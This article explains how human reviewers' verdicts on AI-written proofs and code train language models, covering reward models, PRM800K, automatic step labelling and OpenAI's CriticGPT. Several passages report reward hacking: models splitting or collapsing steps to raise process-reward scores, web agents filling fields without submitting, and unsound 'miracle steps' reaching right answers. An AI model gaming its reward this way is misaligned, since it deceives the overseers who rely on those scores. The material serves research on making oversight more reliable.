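# Human review of AI-written code and reasoning as a training signal

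## What reviewers check and how their verdicts train a model

Human review of AI-written code and reasoning is one way developers train large language models. A person reads a program, proof or worked solution written by a model and judges whether its logic holds. The developer uses these verdicts to change the model, or to build an automatic grader that judges far more output than people could read. Reviewers include hourly contractors, research mathematicians, and maintainers of software projects, who decide which code changes to accept.

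Developers use reviewers' verdicts during post-training, when they train a model that has already learned to predict text to answer questions and complete tasks. Post-training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of work reviewers approve, including faulty work if they approve it.

### Logical faults

A logical fault is a false or unsupported step in an argument, a contradiction between steps, or code whose logic fails on some valid input.

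A solver asked for the largest root of x² = 3x might divide both sides by x and answer 3. The answer is right, but the division is valid only if x is not 0, and 0 is the equation's other root. A sound solution rewrites the equation as x(x − 3) = 0, finds the roots 0 and 3, and picks the larger. If the solver were asked for the smallest root instead, dividing by x would give the wrong answer.

Programs have faults of the same sort. This function should return the largest number in a list:

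```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function returns 7 for [2, 7, 5] and 6 for [-4, 6]. But it returns 0 for [-3, -1], which isn't in the list, because neither number exceeds the starting value of 0. Starting from the first element would fix this, though an empty list would need separate handling.

Research papers divide faults into narrower categories. The list of errors in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) includes invalid inferences, theorems applied without their hypotheses, assumptions not given in the problem, self-contradictions, and solutions that answer a different question. Dividing by x without establishing that x is nonzero applies a rule without its hypothesis. *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) adds the invalid converse,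 which reads "if A then B" as "if B then A", and the missing branch, where the reasoning skips a case. The function above has a missing branch because its author forgot lists with only negative numbers.

Gaps are harder to see, because every line on the page may be true. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems for testing models, includes an example where a model had to prove that no group with 396 elements is "simple" (roughly, that every such group breaks down into smaller ones). The model added up the elements of several families of subgroups, got 593, and declared a contradiction because the group has only 396. This count works only if the subgroups barely overlap, which the model never proved. Proving it is a difficult part of the problem.

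### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives a model training feedback on the final result only, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. An outcome grader sees the answer 3 and marks the whole solution correct, which also rewards the division by x. A reviewer who labels steps can mark only the division as wrong. With code, the outcome is usually whether the program passes its tests, and the faulty function passes any test that includes a positive number.

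Outcome feedback is also imprecise when the answer is wrong. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a five-step solution with an error in the third step. Outcome training may penalise the entire sequence, including the two correct steps at the start, and does not show where the error occurred.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school arithmetic problems. A model trained only on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions step by step got nearly as many wrong, 22.3%. But when human annotators read the solutions that reached the right answer, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitating model's.

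In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined solutions in which a small model trained on outcome rewards had reached the right answer by unsound reasoning. The most common of the six classes of error, with 34 of 131 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 cases were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases the correct expression simply appeared after some confused working. The paper calls these "miracle steps" and offers a plausible explanation, which is that the model could often get the answer without the derivation, perhaps from memory. When the model had to answer with no working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for 83% of the miracle-step problems, against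 63% of problems with other faults. Rewarding the answer alone reinforces this shortcut.

Stronger models reach correct answers through unsound reasoning less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved by bad reasoning, and found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because they chose the problems this way, the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

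### How reviewers look for faults

Reading takes less effort than any other review method. Reviewers can readily spot contradictions, abrupt jumps and answers to the wrong question this way, but they tend to miss errors in steps that look routine, such as dividing by x or starting a counter at 0.

A reviewer can instead solve the problem independently and compare the results. For example, a reviewer who has already found the roots 0 and 3 will notice that a solution mentions only one of them. This method is slow and only works for reviewers who can solve the problem. Mang and colleagues had to discard four problems that were too hard for their annotators or left the annotators unsure about the solution.

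Code has the advantage that reviewers can run it, which exposes crashes and wrong outputs on the inputs they try. Writing tests is more deliberate, because the reviewer thinks of inputs that might break the program, such as an empty list or a list of negative numbers. A test for [-3, -1] takes seconds to write, but the reviewer must first suspect that negative numbers might matter.

Comparing a solution with a reference quickly catches wrong results and missing cases, but a reviewer may reject a sound solution because it takes a different path. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study behind the PRM800K collection of step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) withheld it to avoid that bias. They supplied only the final answer, which could help reviewers clear up their own misunderstandings. In the x² =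 3x example, a reviewer couldn't tell from the final answer that a root was lost.

### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. (Some papers, including that of Mang and colleagues, use "false positive" to mean a right answer with unsound reasoning.) Suppose a reviewer sees 200 solutions, 50 of them faulty, and approves all the sound ones plus 10 of the faulty ones. The false positive rate is 20%, and about 6% of the approved solutions are faulty. If the same reviewer then sees 200 solutions to harder problems, 150 of them faulty, the same 20% rate lets through 30 faulty solutions alongside 50 sound ones, and 38% of the approved solutions are faulty. A rate that is harmless on easy problems can therefore ruin the training data on hard ones, even if the reviewer hasn't got any worse.

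Calculating the rate requires knowing which solutions are faulty. Testers check reviewers' verdicts against a gold label, which is the verdict they treat as true. The gold label often comes from experts or the researchers running the project, so it can be wrong too. For code, a single failing input can show that a solution is faulty.

Where no gold label exists, developers rely on reviewer agreement, which is how often two reviewers who judge the same output independently give the same verdict. Uesato and colleagues had two people label 20% of their training solutions and dropped annotators who agreed too little with the others. In their evaluation, even careful raters often disagreed about school arithmetic. The 19.8% figure above averages over raters. It falls to 7.9% if a solution counts as faulty only when both raters found an error, and rises to 31.7% if one rater is enough. So when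 at least one rater found an error, both did only about a quarter of the time. The comparison between supervision methods depends on these same labels, and Uesato and colleagues call the trace error rates noisy.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Two reviewers who each mark 90% of steps as correct at random, without reading them, will agree 82% of the time. Two careful reviewers can also miss the same kinds of error.

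### From verdict to training

Most ways of training on reviewers' verdicts begin with a reward model, which learns to predict the verdicts and whose scores then stand in for them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers do this because they want the reward to reflect human judgement without asking a human each time. If the verdicts are step labels, the result is a process reward model (PRM), which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution. Three steps at 0.98, 0.30 and 0.97 give about 0.29, so one doubtful step makes the whole score low. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions, and forty steps at 0.98 each give only about 0.45.

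Reviewers may instead compare two outputs and pick the better. The usual reward model then gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a reviewer prefers A to B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. This method has a drawback for logical faults, because the preferred answer is often just the better of those on offer and all of them may be incorrect, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods.

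Whatever its form, the reward model learns from what reviewers approved, including the kinds of errors they tend to miss. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that process reward models, because they are learned, can be biased and vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without getting better at the intended task.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to the same problem and keeps the one with the highest score. The model that writes the answers doesn't change. Uesato and colleagues drew 96 samples per problem and chose among them using both a PRM and the number of samples that shared an answer. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% under plain majority voting to 14.1%, and right answers with a wrong step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. But selection also favors faulty solutions that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. If a reward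 model passes one faulty solution in five, and all ten samples for a hard problem are faulty, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, provided the errors are independent.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model. It is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from a reward model trained on human verdicts. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that in the simplest version, the update is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. Over many rounds, the model can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates and, where people supply the verdicts, towards whatever persuades them.

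Verdicts can also decide which text a model learns from. A developer who filters keeps the approved solutions, discards the rest, and trains the model to imitate what is left. A careful reader's verdict would remove the solution that divides by x, which filtering by final answer keeps. A less drastic method, masking, keeps the faulty stretch in the example as context but leaves it out of the error that training tries to reduce, so the model doesn't learn to write it. This suits a solution that goes wrong and then recovers in a way worth imitating. Some reviewers write the repair themselves. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe), a second-hand account of paid mathematics work, describes a reviewer who marks the first failing line and supplies a corrected step. The model continues from there, and it typically takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution.

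In the last route, people test an automatic grader, which then supplies the reward on its own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Two of its authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen points in various training runs, using the same rubric (a list of scoring criteria) as the grader. The grader's scores were close to theirs, differing by 0.095 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. But the sample is small, and a low average difference could still hide a particular kind of fault that the grader always misses.

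### Human review in 2026

Much of today's reinforcement learning scores answers without a human verdict. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the answer with a known solution or runs tests. Lambert (2026), in the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists this, RLHF and imitation of examples as the three methods of post-training. The talk cites an estimate that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Where no program can check the result, developers rely heavily on language models as graders, according to Lambert.

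People have largely moved to other parts of the process. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people in the industry. Contractors build the tasks and check their quality, and a second person may solve a task blind to show that it is feasible. The interviewees worried most about models gaming the graders. One researcher also said that many solutions pass the unit tests but some are plainly better engineered, which the tests can't detect.

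Price explains much of the shift. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, puts a human comparison at $1 to more than $10 and an AI one at under a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. That distinction probably matters more than the raw error rate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. This is plausible for scattered mistakes, which partly cancel out. But a grader that approves every division by x, even when x could be zero, makes the same mistake each time, and the model can learn to exploit it.

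Lambert's textbook concludes that people remain essential for establishing ground truth and for work at the edge of what models can do. Supplying this human work is a large business. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of experts work with one supplier, Mercor, and cites an estimate of at least $17 billion for the industry. But the verdicts that developers buy may not always be human. In International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers say that colleagues have lost the work for letting AI do the rating. One contractor, who had worked for several firms, admitted to sometimes choosing at random.

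## PRM800K: human labels on each step of a mathematical solution

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision in 2022 and found that the two led to nearly equal accuracy on final answers. Outcome supervision needed only one to four tokens (word fragments) of human-written text per problem, while imitating full solutions needed hundreds. The case for process supervision therefore depended on the quality of the reasoning. One model trained on answers correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

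Only 21 of 91 candidate reviewers passed the entry test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. A major mistake was a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers later discarded the work of four of the 21, who agreed with other reviewers less than 75% of the time. This removed a fifth of the labels and left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Reviewers marked only the first major mistake in each solution. Every earlier step then counted as correct, and everything from the mistake onwards as incorrect.

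These reviewers agreed more about the training solutions than the evaluation solutions. The training solutions came from problems the model usually got wrong, and two reviewers gave the same verdict on the first wrong step 92% of the time. The evaluation solutions all had right answers, and reviewers agreed 87% of the time about whether the reasoning was sound. But they approved most of the evaluation solutions, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.915 for the training solutions and 0.34 for the evaluation solutions. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong answers usually having a fairly clear-cut cause, while a bad step on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

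The human labels also added little to the reward model. Uesato and colleagues compared their PRM with an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right. Choosing among 96 solutions with the PRM left 14.1% of answers wrong, against 14.8% with the ORM. Of the solutions with right answers, 3.5% of those chosen by the PRM contained a bad step, against 4.4% for the ORM. The ORM's scores for single steps matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the answer-based labels it had trained on (77%). Perhaps learning to recognize a bad step is easier for a model than learning to work out the answer. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

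OpenAI ran its own comparison in 2023, with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. Lightman and colleagues named the set of labels PRM800K.

### The labelling task

A version of GPT-4 trained to write one step per line generated solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions that was then hard for language models. A reviewer read each solution from the beginning and marked every step as positive, negative or neutral.

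Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral is for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution, and all remaining steps are negative. A sentence that correctly restates the problem is therefore neutral under the appendix's definition, but seems to be positive under the main text's. A subtly misleading step is neutral in the main text and probably negative in the appendix.

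The published labels seem to follow the appendix. In one record, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The reviewer marked the first two steps neutral because they only describe what the solver is going to do. The third step gives 200,000 as 2⁵ · 10⁴, which is actually 320,000. The reviewer marked it negative, and the review ended there.

The paper illustrates the task with a simpler problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the solver must find the numerator. The model's solution begins like this:

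1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Multiplying out gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
5. So 5x = 6x − 14.

All five steps are valid, and one more gives x = 14. The reviewer could see that 14 was the right answer but had no worked solution to compare with. Suppose the model had multiplied only the first term in the bracket, written 5x = 6x − 7 in step 5, and answered 7. The reviewer would know from the answer that something was wrong, but would still have to check the lines one at a time to find the mistake.

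A true step can still get a negative label. The written instructions told reviewers to reject any step they would need pencil and paper to verify, on the grounds that the model hadn't explained it well enough. Reviewers were also told to reject steps that led straight into an obvious dead end. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns to score steps on a mixture of correctness, clarity and good sense.

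The instructions also cover dividing by x when x could be 0. In their example, a solver working on x² + x = 0 writes that if x is not 0, then dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0, and answers −1. The division is acceptable because the solver stated the condition. The reviewer should reject the final line because the solver never went back to the case x = 0. To catch this error, a reviewer has to notice the missing case as well as check the written steps.

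Reviewers stopped at the first negative step, partly because an earlier design had gone badly. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, they rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. The solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and reviewers stopped at the first error. This kept labeling costs low, and reviewers did not have to decide whether a valid deduction from a false line counts as correct. It also simplified the comparison with outcome supervision. For a sound solution, the two kinds of feedback carry the same information, and for a faulty one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

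Before joining the second phase, each reviewer had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of work. They removed reviewers whose labeling quality fell too far and used the results to write training material about common mistakes. The 75% threshold is a minimum for admission, not a measure of how accurate the finished labels are.

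Reviewers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Lightman and colleagues discarded the quality-control labels and those from reviews that the reviewer couldn't complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

### Choosing solutions that fool the reward model

Labelling obvious mistakes does little to improve a reward model, so Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their current PRM rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and a high score means the PRM failed to detect the error. A program graded the answers, and it occasionally made mistakes. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the generator wrote new solutions, the PRM ranked them, reviewers labelled the most convincing wrong ones, and the researchers retrained the PRM on all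 the labels so far.

As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the right answer, compared with 85.1% in the first. This probably made the labels more reliable, since Uesato and colleagues' reviewers agreed much more on solutions with a clear mistake. But it also left PRM800K with relatively few examples of right answers reached by bad reasoning, which outcome supervision can't detect.

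Lightman and colleagues estimate that selecting solutions this way is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. Repeating the human data collection would have cost too much, so in the experiment behind this figure the finished PRM replaced the human reviewers and labelled solutions for much smaller reward models. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The estimate comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, and the result for the largest selected dataset fell slightly below its line.

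The simulation also left out the retraining between rounds. When Lightman and colleagues added it, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better than those trained without it. So the 2.6-fold gain is an estimate for a simpler procedure than the one that produced PRM800K.

### From step labels to one score

The PRM scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so a solution can have about a 40% chance of containing an error even if no single step is especially doubtful.

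Multiplying the PRM's step probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is correct if each one assumes that all earlier steps are correct. This condition matters because errors in a solution are not independent. The PRM's probabilities roughly meet it because reviewers in the second phase stopped at the first negative step, so the PRM trained almost entirely on steps preceded only by accepted steps.

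An alternative is to score a solution by its weakest step. If nine steps score 0.99 and one scores 0.65, the product of the scores is about 0.59, almost the same as for ten steps at 0.95, but the minimum is 0.65 rather than 0.95. The choice hardly mattered in practice. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and the four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the 500 test problems. The product with neutral steps counted as positive did best, solving two more problems than the next best combination.

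### What the PRM achieved

The test used 500 MATH problems that neither reward model had trained on. The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's choice had the right answer for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's choice and 69.6% for the most common answer. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams that the model couldn't have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for the most common answer.

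The two reward models were trained on different kinds of data. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the PRM, while the PRM learned from solutions chosen because they were deceptive. To make a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues again used the large PRM in place of human labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. Step labels from the large PRM worked best at every dataset size. A single label for the whole solution, marked correct only if the large PRM accepted every step, worked second best. Labels based only on the final answer worked worst. The gap between the two whole-solution labels suggests that some of the benefit comes from rejecting right answers reached through faulty reasoning. The gap between step labels and the better whole-solution label suggests that knowing where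 the error is also helps. I expect labels from one model to be more consistent than labels from many people, so the advantage of step labels might be smaller with human reviewers.

The test also graded solutions only by their final answers, so the 78.2% doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound. The paper gives examples of mistakes that the PRM missed. In one, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The generator counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The PRM accepted the faulty line, which reads naturally.

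Lightman and colleagues kept the generator fixed and never used the PRM to train it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) nonetheless described the method as directly training a model to reason in ways people endorse, and counted this as a safety benefit. The experiment showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at evaluating finished solutions, but left open whether they also make a generator better at solving problems.

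Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with DeepMind's result to the amount of data. In their simulation, training on a small number of step labels worked about as well as training on a large number of outcome labels, and process supervision did better only as the number of step labels grew.

### Replacing the reviewers

Few research groups could afford to collect another dataset like PRM800K. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) showed how to label steps without people. A model finishes a partial solution several times, and a program checks the final answers. If some of them are right, the last step of the partial solution counts as correct.

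This procedure measures whether a step can still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If the task is to find the largest root of x² = 3x, a solver who divides by x without considering x = 0 will still answer 3 every time, so the division gets a perfect label. A valid step in a hard problem also gets a bad label if the model can't finish the solution from there.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team compared these sampled labels with human labels and with labels from a language model that judged each step directly. They trained a PRM on each kind of label, then tested it on best-of-8 selection, graded by final answer, and on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions.

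| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best-of-8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human reviewers (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels were clearly the best for locating errors, with the least data, but came third of the four at picking right answers. None of the PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. Best-of-8 grading penalises a PRM for giving such a solution a low score, but not for overlooking the fault. Several public PRMs had largely turned into answer checkers, giving their lowest score to the last step, where the answer usually appears, in more than 40%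 of solutions.

ProcessBench includes some solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 50% of these solutions from MATH and 28% of those from Omni-MATH, a harder, olympiad-level set. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the error in 10% and 1%. Training on human labels therefore helped the PRM find these errors, even though PRM800K contains few such solutions, but it still missed at least half of the errors in each set.

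The comparison isn't completely fair, because PRM800K also has different problems and solutions from the Qwen data. Only the model judge and the Qwen team's own sampling labeled the same solutions. Still, sampled labels did enough worse than the other two that Zhang and colleagues stopped relying on them alone. They kept a solution only if sampling and the model judge agreed on where its first error was, which removed about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the rest located errors about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM used this filter and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, well above the 56.5 for the PRM trained on human labels. It also beat majority voting, scoring 67.6%. By early 2025, then, developers could build a better PRM without new human step labels than with PRM800K alone.

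### Why step rewards added little in reinforcement learning

A PRM that picks well among finished solutions may still be a poor reward to train on, because reinforcement learning can push the model towards mistakes that the PRM fails to penalize.

Uesato and colleagues had already used a PRM to train a model in 2022. At each point in a solution, the model proposed 96 possible next steps and the PRM chose one, until the model reached an answer. The model then trained on these solutions. Its error rate when answering each problem once, without help from a reward model, fell from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training on solutions selected by the ORM lowered it further, to 31.2%. Training on solutions filtered by final answer lowered it to 35.0%, so the human step labels gave almost no advantage over an answer key.

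*Math-Shepherd* reported more encouraging results. Reinforcement learning with its automatic step rewards raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. But these gains are relative to the model before training, so they don't measure how much step rewards improve on outcome rewards.

Then the field largely turned to rewards from checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model that helped popularise this approach, describes how training against a learned reward model for helpfulness led to reward hacking and worse performance on complex reasoning. To train reasoning, the developers used fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. They had tried PRMs early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their reasons: a step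 is hard to define in general reasoning, its correctness is hard to judge, and a learned step reward is prone to hacking and needs regular retraining.

The hacking results partly from how the reward is calculated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the reward for each step to the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct, so the rewards add up to the logarithm of the product score. No probability exceeds 1, so no step's reward can exceed zero, and each extra step rated below 1 lowers the total. Ten steps rated 0.95 each give a total of about −0.51. If the model compresses the same reasoning into one step and the PRM rates that step 0.80, the total rises to −0.22, although the solution is no sounder.

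Averaging the step scores instead creates the opposite incentive. If 8 of 10 steps are correct, the average is 0.80, and adding ten trivial but correct steps raises it to 0.90 without fixing the two wrong ones. *ScalePRM* (2025) observed both problems in training. Models broke simple operations into needless sub-steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, and they collapsed their solutions into a single step under another formula that divided by the number of steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained with one version of the reward also learned to put its whole solution in one step.

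Work from 2025 and 2026 has addressed some of these problems. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the solver's latest attempts. This removes the need for step labels and makes the reward model less likely to become outdated as the solver changes. *VeriGate* aims to add step feedback while keeping the reliability of the answer check.

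The clearest evidence that step rewards can help comes from video editing, a task with many actions, where a single verdict at the end gives little guidance. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model trained with a constant step reward overused rewarded habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. It ran out of turns in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. The researchers then reduced the step reward to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. On three types of task, the average score was about the same as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth, which involved fine cutting, the model improved on its score before training by 0.141, against 0.050 with outcome rewards alone. Step rewards seem to be most useful early in training, before the model learns to exploit them.

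*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a similar problem with web agents. An agent rewarded for each field it filled in kept filling in fields and never submitted the form. Giving step rewards only after a successful submission prevents this, but an agent that has not yet succeeded then has nothing to learn from. The guide recommends rewarding progress that a program can confirm from the state of the page, and adding rewards for efficiency once the agent sometimes succeeds. For feedback on the reasoning itself, it favours training the agent to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. This avoids a separate reward model that the agent could learn to fool, but the agent's reasoning can only be as sound as the stronger model's.

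## CriticGPT: paid reviewers looking for bugs in ChatGPT's code

The reviewers who labelled PRM800K knew the right answer to every problem, but a request to ChatGPT for, say, a function that opens a file safely has no answer key and usually comes without tests. OpenAI tried giving the people who rate ChatGPT's code a critic, a model that reads the code first and comments on what seems wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compares this model, called CriticGPT, with OpenAI's paid reviewers, working both with and without its help.

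The idea came from an earlier OpenAI experiment on summaries. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws by imitating critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story takes place in a video game. Reviewers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. The gain was just as large for flaws that people had deliberately planted in misleading summaries. But a useful critic has to name the flaw as well as detect that an answer is flawed, and the researchers found no clear sign that larger models were closing the gap between the two abilities.

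### The reviewers and the planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues drew their reviewers from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline a task. They declined only 4% of tasks, typically because the task was broken or not in English. Almost all the code came from the data OpenAI collected for ChatGPT's own RLHF training. The researchers kept answers that were at least half Python and showed reviewers only the largest block of code.

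OpenAI wanted to measure what reviewers miss, but ChatGPT's answers don't come with a list of their bugs, and many contain no serious ones. It therefore paid reviewers to add bugs, which the paper calls tampering. A reviewer edits ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug, then describes it as if they had found it in a code review. This description, called the reference bug, serves as the gold label.

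In the paper's illustration, a user wants a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's version builds n separate empty lists, and the reviewer changes one line:

```
def n_lists(n):
    return [ [] ] * n      # before: [ [] for _ in range(n) ]
```

For n = 3, both versions print a list of three empty lists. But the new version creates one empty list and refers to it three times, so adding a 7 to the first list adds it to all three. A test that only checks for three empty lists will pass. To find the fault, a reviewer has to modify one of the lists or already know how Python repeats a list.

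Reviewers could also test their bugs on a critic model, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to spot. The researchers replaced the critic twice during the project, so much of the data targets the weaknesses of plain ChatGPT, and much of it targets those of an early CriticGPT. Choosing bugs this way should have put the models at a disadvantage in the later comparison with people, since nobody screened out the bugs that a second person would catch. Judging by the token counts in the paper, reviewers tampered with roughly 7,300 programs.

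### How reviewers rated critiques

After planting a bug, the reviewer compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the reviewer's own bug description. For each critique, the reviewer answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Does it point out the reference bug?
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick?
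- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it compared with the other three?

Reviewers also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues checked a random sample of the work. They tended to overrate their own descriptions, though reviewers occasionally admitted that a model had done better. In the final evaluation, no reviewers rated their own critiques.

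The reference bug makes critiques much easier to judge. A critique can sound expert but miss the one fault that matters, or make an obscure claim that takes an hour to check. A reviewer who has just planted a bug can quickly tell whether a critique mentions it. Without a reference bug, reviewers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed significantly more when they had one, and they agreed more on whether a critique included the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar difference in mathematics, where reviewers agreed far more about solutions with a clear-cut error. However, high agreement on a known bug shows only that reviewers can recognize its description, not that they could have found it.

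The disagreement seems to have damaged training too. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on code that nobody had tampered with, the critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model.

### Training the critic

CriticGPT is a GPT-4 model trained with RLHF, much like ChatGPT. Its reward model learned from the reviewers' overall rankings of the critiques.

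A search procedure controls how many comments the finished critique contains. It forces the critic to quote a passage of the code and then comment on it. The procedure samples four continuations, keeps the two with the best reward scores, and extends each in the same way. After four rounds, it has 28 critiques to choose from. It picks the one with the highest reward score after adding a bonus for each quoted passage.

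The size of the bonus determines how thorough the critique will be. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique wins. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one wins. In most experiments, McAleese and colleagues used a setting that produced an average of four comments per critique.

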